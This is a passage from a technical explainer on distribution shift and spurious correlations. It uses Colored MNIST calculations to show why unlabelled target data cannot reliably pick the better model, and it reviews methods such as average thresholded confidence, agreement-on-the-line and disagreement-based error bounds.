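One option is to balance the training data, which accounts for most of ERM's improvement in the results from Li and colleagues. Another is to minimise the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this fails on its own in large networks, because such networks can fit every training example, leaving almost no loss in any group. Adding stronger regularisation or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

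The starting point of training also affects accuracy in the target domain. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, EQRM reached 53.4% accuracy in the reversed target when trained from random initial weights and 71.4% when trained after a few initial rounds of ERM. The same change raised VREx's accuracy from 55.2% to 71.6%.

In tests by Li and colleagues, larger pretrained networks did not solve the problem. They trained a linear classifier on the features of EVA, an image model with a billion parameters. It averaged 90.7% on OfficeHome, compared with 66.5% for a ResNet-50. On Colored MNIST, however, it averaged 51.3%, almost the same as the ResNet-50's 51.5%.

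## What unlabelled target data can and cannot show

The fifth hospital may have thousands of scans long before any doctor has time to label them for testing the classifier. An engineer can often tell from the scans alone that this hospital differs from the other four. Telling which candidate model will work there is much harder, and on Colored MNIST it is impossible without further assumptions.

### Two explanations for the same images

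An image's shape and colour each predict a label, and checking whether the two predictions agree doesn't require the true label. They agree on 67.5% of the pooled source images and 30% of the target images, so the shift is easy to see.

To see what could have caused it, let a be the accuracy of shape in the target and c the accuracy of colour. If their errors are independent, as in Colored MNIST, then:

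share of images on which they agree = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

The true values, a = 0.75 and c = 0.10, give 0.30. But so do other values, including some where colour is as reliable as ever and shape has reversed:

| | Colour reversed | Shape reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the colour rule | 10% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the shape rule | 75% | 21.4% |
| Images on which the two agree | 30% | 30% |
| Red images | 50% | 50% |
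| Better rule for the target | Shape | Colour |

The unlabelled images are the same in both columns, so no analysis of them can tell an engineer which column is true. They do narrow the options, because the formula can also be written as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2c − 1)

With 30% agreement, the left side is −0.4, so exactly one of the two features must now be less than 50% accurate. If both had reversed, with accuracies of 25% and 15%, they would agree on 67.5% of the images, as in the sources, and the shift would be undetectable without labels.

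Even this depends on the errors being independent. If they are correlated, shape could be 75% accurate and colour 55%, with both right on 30% of the images, only shape right on 45% and only colour right on 25%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y | X) in the target. Every estimation method therefore relies on some such assumption. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists several, such as knowing how common each class is in the target.

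### What an engineer gains by knowing the stable feature

Suppose the engineer knows that shape is still 75% accurate and that its errors are independent of colour's. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows that this is enough to work out what colour now means. In a simplified version of the method, the engineer uses the shape rule to give each target image a provisional label. Among the red images, 30% get label 1. Since a quarter of the provisional labels are wrong, the engineer corrects this figure:

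P(label 1 given red) = (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10

In the target domain, a red digit has label 1 only 10% of the time, so the engineer can treat red as evidence against label 1. The full method, Stable Feature Boosting, reached 88.1% accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 89.9% for a network trained on labelled target images.

The engineer has to assume that the right feature is stable, though. If they assumed colour was stable, they would conclude from the same calculation that shape had reversed, and the combined classifier would label every image by colour, with 10% accuracy. Retraining a model on its own predictions doesn't help either. In a simulation with one stable and one reversed feature, ERM's target accuracy was 9.9% both before and after this retraining.

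Many domain adaptation methods use unlabelled target data in training, often to make the network's features similar in source and target. On Colored MNIST, this can encourage the network to use colour, because half of the digits are red in both domains. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested such methods on three benchmarks with spurious correlations, including Colored MNIST, and found that some did worse than ERM. The paper's own method, which trains for the worst of a set of plausible targets, beat ERM by 49.5 points on a dataset of celebrity faces but by only 6.6 on Colored MNIST.

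### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. If these probabilities are right on average, the mean confidence on target images equals the accuracy there. Networks are often overconfident in new domains, so Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out source images.
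2. Find the confidence threshold that puts the same share of source images below it. With a 15% error rate, 15% of the images fall below the threshold.
3. Use the share of target images below this threshold as the estimate of the target error.

Estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled target data often works well. On new photographs collected to imitate ImageNet, the estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, but they were off by 7 to 18 points when the target contained new kinds of object within familiar classes.

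The Colored MNIST probabilities show what ATC would estimate for three ideal classifiers. The second is the most accurate source classifier, which always follows colour but is more confident when shape agrees:

| Classifier | Mean confidence in the target | ATC estimate | True target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Follows colour, adjusts confidence by shape | 74% | 68% | 10% |
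| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The colour-only classifier is 85% confident on every red or green digit. Because red and green remain equally common, nothing about its confidence changes in the target, and it is still credited with 85% accuracy. (The calculation breaks ties in confidence at random.)

The second classifier is less confident when the features conflict, which happens more often in the target. Its ATC estimate therefore falls from 85% to 68%, but the true drop is much larger. The estimate correctly ranks this classifier below the shape rule. But if shape had reversed instead, the images and estimates would be identical and the ranking would be wrong, because the classifier would be 85% accurate and the shape rule 21.4% accurate.

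ATC can still estimate the error rate correctly in some cases when a spurious correlation changes. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple problem where an invariant feature separates the classes perfectly and the classifier makes some use of it. All the errors and all the predictions below the threshold then occur on examples where the spurious feature indicates the wrong class. If such examples become twice as common, both the error rate and the estimate double. In Colored MNIST, label noise means that the error rate and the estimate no longer change together. The second classifier is wrong on 35% of the conflicts in the sources and 96% of them in the target, with the same confidence in both.

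### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Another approach that needs no labels is to measure how often pairs of models make the same prediction. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted target agreement against source agreement for many pairs of networks. When target accuracy rose linearly with source accuracy, target agreement also rose linearly with source agreement, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. An engineer can therefore fit the agreement line without target labels and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. Baek and colleagues also propose using agreement to guide model selection, by choosing the model with the highest source accuracy if agreement lies on a line.

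On eight datasets with a clear line, the best version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points. Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images, had no clear line for accuracy or agreement, so the check would have given a useful warning there.

It would give false reassurance on Colored MNIST if the candidates were like those in the earlier calculation, which follow colour on a random fraction of the conflicts. Take pairs of candidates with the same fraction, each choosing its conflicts independently:

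| Conflicts on which each follows colour | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Source agreement | Target agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 42.5% | 83.8% | 65.0% |
| 70% | 82% | 29.5% | 86.4% | 70.6% |
| 90% | 84% | 16.5% | 94.2% | 87.4% |

Agreement rises in both domains while target accuracy falls, because the candidates increasingly make the same mistakes. After the probit transformation that Baek and colleagues use, the three agreement points lie close to a rising line. That line would predict a target accuracy of about two-thirds for the last candidate, which classifies one target image in six correctly.

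### A more cautious estimate

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier estimates, including ATC, usually overstated accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy fell. They therefore proposed an upper bound on the error. For each candidate, they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with it on source images and disagree with it on target images. Leaving out sampling error, the bound is:

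target error ≤ source error + (target disagreement − source disagreement)

The bound holds if the candidate's error rises by no more from source to target than its disagreement with the critic does. In tests on 11 image datasets, excluding networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable, one version of the bound held in 99% of cases. ATC's estimate was at least as high as the true error in only 30% of cases.

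For the colour rule on Colored MNIST, the best critic based on shape and colour is the shape rule. Disagreement between the two rules rises by 37.5 points, so the bound on the colour rule's error is 15% + 37.5% = 52.5%. Its true error rises by 75 points, twice as much, to 90%. The bound for the shape rule is 62.5%, so choosing the rule with the lower bound would again select colour.

A badly trained critic can also make the bound too low, as *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out. On Colored MNIST, the bound fails even with the best possible critic.

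### How often these estimates rank models correctly

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without target labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy, which is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it puts them in reverse order. Averaging their results by type of shift gives:

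| Type of shift | Datasets | ATC | Agreement | All ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption, such as blur | 4 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Image style | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Data collection | 8 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Camera location | 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Subgroup where a spurious correlation fails | 3 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

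One method's scores went in the wrong direction on most datasets, and leaving that method out would raise every value in the last column except the bottom one. The other five datasets don't fit these categories.

The datasets in the last row are Waterbirds, celebrity faces and chest X-rays. Some methods did well on one and badly on another. Difference of confidences, which measures how much confidence drops in the target, had a correlation of 0.83 on Waterbirds and −0.75 on the X-rays. An engineer who relied on it for the X-rays would tend to pick the worse models.

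Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. In the photographs of faces, most blond people are women, and ERM models often classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence.

Each of these three targets is a single group, so all its examples have the same label, which could also mislead some methods. To check this, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on one class at a time in PACS, which has no strong spurious correlation. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. The comparison supports this for those five methods, though PACS differs from the other datasets in other ways too.

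### Learning from many domains when to trust a feature

With enough source domains, an engineer may be able to learn which changes in the inputs make a feature unreliable. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, propose the following procedure:

1. Fit a separate predictor for each subset of the features, using the pooled source data.
2. Summarise the inputs in each source domain, for example by their variances and correlations, and record each predictor's error there.
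3. Train a selector that uses the summary to choose the predictor with the lowest expected error.
4. Summarise the unlabelled target inputs and let the selector choose.

In the main simulation, the outcome Y is the sum of a hidden cause, an observed cause and noise. A third variable, X, gives indirect information about the hidden cause. X normally improves predictions but worsens them if it becomes too noisy, and the extra noise raises its variance. The selector had a mean squared error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using X and 3.38 for never using it. When no source domain had any shift, the selector could not learn when to drop X and did no better than always using it.

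The gains on real data were smaller. Zuo and Wang predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, treating each of 730 days as a domain. The selector's error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary least squares. A model that adjusted all its coefficients to the day's summary had the lowest error, 30.4. On income data from 51 American states and territories, the selector reduced the error from 0.617 to 0.614, a small reduction compared with the variation between groups of states.

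The method can't resolve the ambiguity in Colored MNIST, and Zuo and Wang give a similar example of their own. Extra variation in the hidden cause and extra noise in X both raise the variance of X, and can leave the observed inputs with exactly the same distribution. In the first case X becomes more informative about Y, and in the second it becomes less so. Their formulas give these errors when the added variance is 4 and the predictors were fitted on data without shifts:

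| Source of the extra variance | Error without X | Error with X |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise in X | 2.0 | 2.5 |

No selector that sees only the inputs can choose correctly in both cases. If the source domains contain only one of the two shifts, a selector trained on them will learn to choose as if that shift always occurs. The usual Colored MNIST sources contain neither reversal, and colour is the better feature in both source domains, so training on them would not teach a selector to drop it.

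### Using the inputs as a warning

Unlabelled target data are most useful for detecting that source validation may not apply. An engineer can compare how often two candidates that probably rely on different features, such as an ERM network and one trained with a strong invariance penalty, agree on held-out source data and on target data. If one relied on colour and the other on shape, their agreement would fall from 67.5% on source data to 30% on target data. A sample of 100 target images would be plenty to detect this fall, which is about eight standard errors at that sample size.

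A large drop in agreement between the candidates doesn't prove that the chosen model will fail, because blurred images or a reversal of the feature it ignores could also cause the drop. Stable agreement doesn't rule out failure either, because both candidates may rely on colour, or both features may have reversed.

After a large drop, the engineer should look first at the images on which the candidates disagree, which are also the best ones to label. On Colored MNIST, the label of a single such image would point to the correct explanation about 95% of the time. If nobody can label any images, the engineer needs to know how the feature came to predict the label. A radiologist would know, for instance, that a chest tube is a useful cue for a collapsed lung only in X-rays taken after treatment.
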